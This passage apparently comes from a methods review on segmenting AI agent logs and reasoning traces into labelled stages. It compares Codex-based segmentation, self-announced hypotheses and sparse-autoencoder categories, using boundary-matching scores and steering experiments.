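Language models can supply categories as well as apply them, though people still shape the final categories in both of the following examples. *TRACES* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to give free-form tags to 6,897 steps in the written reasoning of two models. This produced 162 different tags for one model and 179 for the other, which the researchers merged by hand into a smaller list. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) starts with a prewritten codebook but lets the labelling model add codes when none fits. Its tool then divides the run into sessions and summarises each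 one.

*AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the labelling model more freedom by not specifying the stages or the number of parts. Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, reads another agent's log and marks each point where that agent starts a different piece of work. Codex also names the pieces, for example "diagnose authentication", and can divide them further.

Zheng and colleagues compared the results with the human stages for 405 of Li and colleagues' runs. They also tested a statistical method with no language model, which uses how strongly neighbouring operations are associated and sets its own threshold for a cut. Label-free segmentation of agent logs therefore does have published boundary scores:

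| Method | B³ F1 | Boundary F1, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.4 | 48.0 |
| Statistical method | 66.3 | 26.6 |
| Small language model, one turn at a time | 65.0 | 25.7 |
| Each recorded step as its own segment | 36.1 | 24.6 |

B³ compares segments instead of boundaries. For each step, precision is the share of steps in its predicted segment that are also in its reference segment, and recall is the share of steps in its reference segment that are also in its predicted segment. B³ is much more forgiving than exact boundary F1. In the twelve-step example, cuts at 5 and 7 instead of 4 and 9 score 70 on B³ and 0 on boundary F1. Making no cuts scores 52 on B³.

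The statistical method is therefore better at grouping steps than at locating boundaries, where it does barely better than treating every step as a segment. Codex does clearly better on both measures. It made 4,496 cuts, while people marked 2,948 stages, so if the score pools all runs, about 40% of its cuts match a human boundary and it finds about 60% of the human boundaries. Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to Codex dividing the work too finely. But the human reference has only five kinds of stage, and a person using it must cut when "diagnose authentication" moves from inspection to patching, even though both belong to the same piece of work.

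The same instruction can also produce parts that are too coarse. On OSWorld-Human, a set of desktop-computer tasks whose steps people worked out and annotated, Codex scored 44.8 on B³, compared with 78.6 for a statistical method and 81.6 for a classifier trained on labels. A language model can evidently make sensible cuts at a different level of detail from the human annotations. It is worth labelling a few logs before relying on one, or stating in the instruction how large a part should be.

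Readable names can also be inconsistent. Codex produced 3,895 different names on the human-annotated runs, and Zheng and colleagues reduced these to 783. This step matters because two runs can be compared only if the same work has the same name in both.

Once the names match, the segments can reveal patterns that are hard to find by reading the logs. Zheng and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts by web-browsing agents at the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty could not explain the results. Failed attempts spent 44.6% of their steps trying to recover from problems, for example by repeating searches, compared with 12.0% for successful ones. This pattern agreed with experts' labels for looping, but a simpler rule based on repeated actions and errors detected the loops just as well. The segments were more useful for showing what kind of recovery the agent had attempted.

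In another case, the segments drew attention to a recurring syntax error in the agents' tool calls. A one-line correction removed the error, and the agents then used 19.0% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on new tasks. The fault was in the software connecting the model to its tools, so the result is evidence that segments help with debugging but provides little evidence about how the model makes decisions.

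### When the agent states its own plan

Another way to get readable boundaries is to have the agent mark them as it works. Wei (2026), in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, instructs coding agents to announce each new hypothesis about the cause of a fault. A segment lasts from one announcement to the next. This method needs no second model, but the agent must be instructed before the run, and the instruction may change how it works.

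Wei then tested whether the actions match the announced hypotheses. Wei removed every statement of the hypotheses from the blocks of actions and had a language model match each block to one of the hypotheses from the same run. The model was right 48.4% of the time, compared with 22.2% by chance. A program that only compared words reached 35.3%, so shared vocabulary accounts for about half of the gain over chance. When Wei left the statements in, accuracy rose to 57.6% because the model could find the answer in the text.

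The announced boundaries were modestly better than arbitrary ones. In a larger comparison on 374 runs, the model matched 49.5% of the announced segments and 43.1% of blocks of equal length. Wei also tried moving all the boundaries earlier or later, and moving them two messages earlier gave the best result. Wei did not test whether this difference is real, but if it is, agents may begin to act on a new hypothesis shortly before announcing it.

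Wei also could not replace the announcements with a marker in the log. Cutting at test runs, the most obvious candidate, did no better than chance. Wei then read 13 logs without seeing the announcements or knowing how many there were, and placed 62 cuts. Of the 40 announced boundaries, 24 were within one step of a cut, compared with 11.5 for random cuts. On the stricter measure $P_k$, Wei's cuts scored 0.452, only slightly better than the 0.488 for random cuts. Wei had designed the method and knew what the boundaries were supposed to mean, so another reader might do worse.

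Even if an agent's actions perfectly match its written plan, the plan may not have caused them. The agent might choose an edit for some other reason and then write a hypothesis that fits it. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) examines by hand how thoughts, actions and results relate in 120 runs, but consistency between them can't rule this out. A better test would replace a hypothesis in the agent's context, such as "the date parser is wrong", with a different one and check whether the agent's next actions follow the new hypothesis.

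If a labelling model reads the agent's explanations, the names it gives segments may repeat the agent's account of itself. Codex received each step's prompt along with the command and a summary of the output. Running the labeller again with only commands and outputs would show which names depend on the agent's own words.

### Categories from inside the model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, instead start from the internal activity of models that write out their reasoning. They average this activity over each sentence and use the averages to train a small sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each sentence with only a few active features. Each feature is a category. A language model then names the categories from examples, so the names affect how people interpret the categories but not which sentences belong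 to them.

For one model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a label written by a person. Five training runs with different random starts produced largely the same features, with an average match of 93.3%. However, researchers chose the range of possible category counts, and language models helped score the candidate sets. The method treats each sentence as a unit, so it finds kinds of reasoning step but does not learn where a longer phase begins or ends.

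Venhoff and colleagues also tested whether the categories can affect behaviour. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes a base model (the model before its reasoning training) towards that kind of step. They used the reasoning model's activity to choose which vector to apply and when. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, applying the vectors closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base model and the reasoning model. For the other five, four of which had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, it closed only about 11%.

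In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, choosing categories at random reduced the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Random vectors made the base model worse. This is stronger evidence than a readable log, because the categories come from the model's activity and applying the right one improves the answers. But Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next words, so the result shows that these categories are enough to guide a base model, though the reasoning model may work differently.
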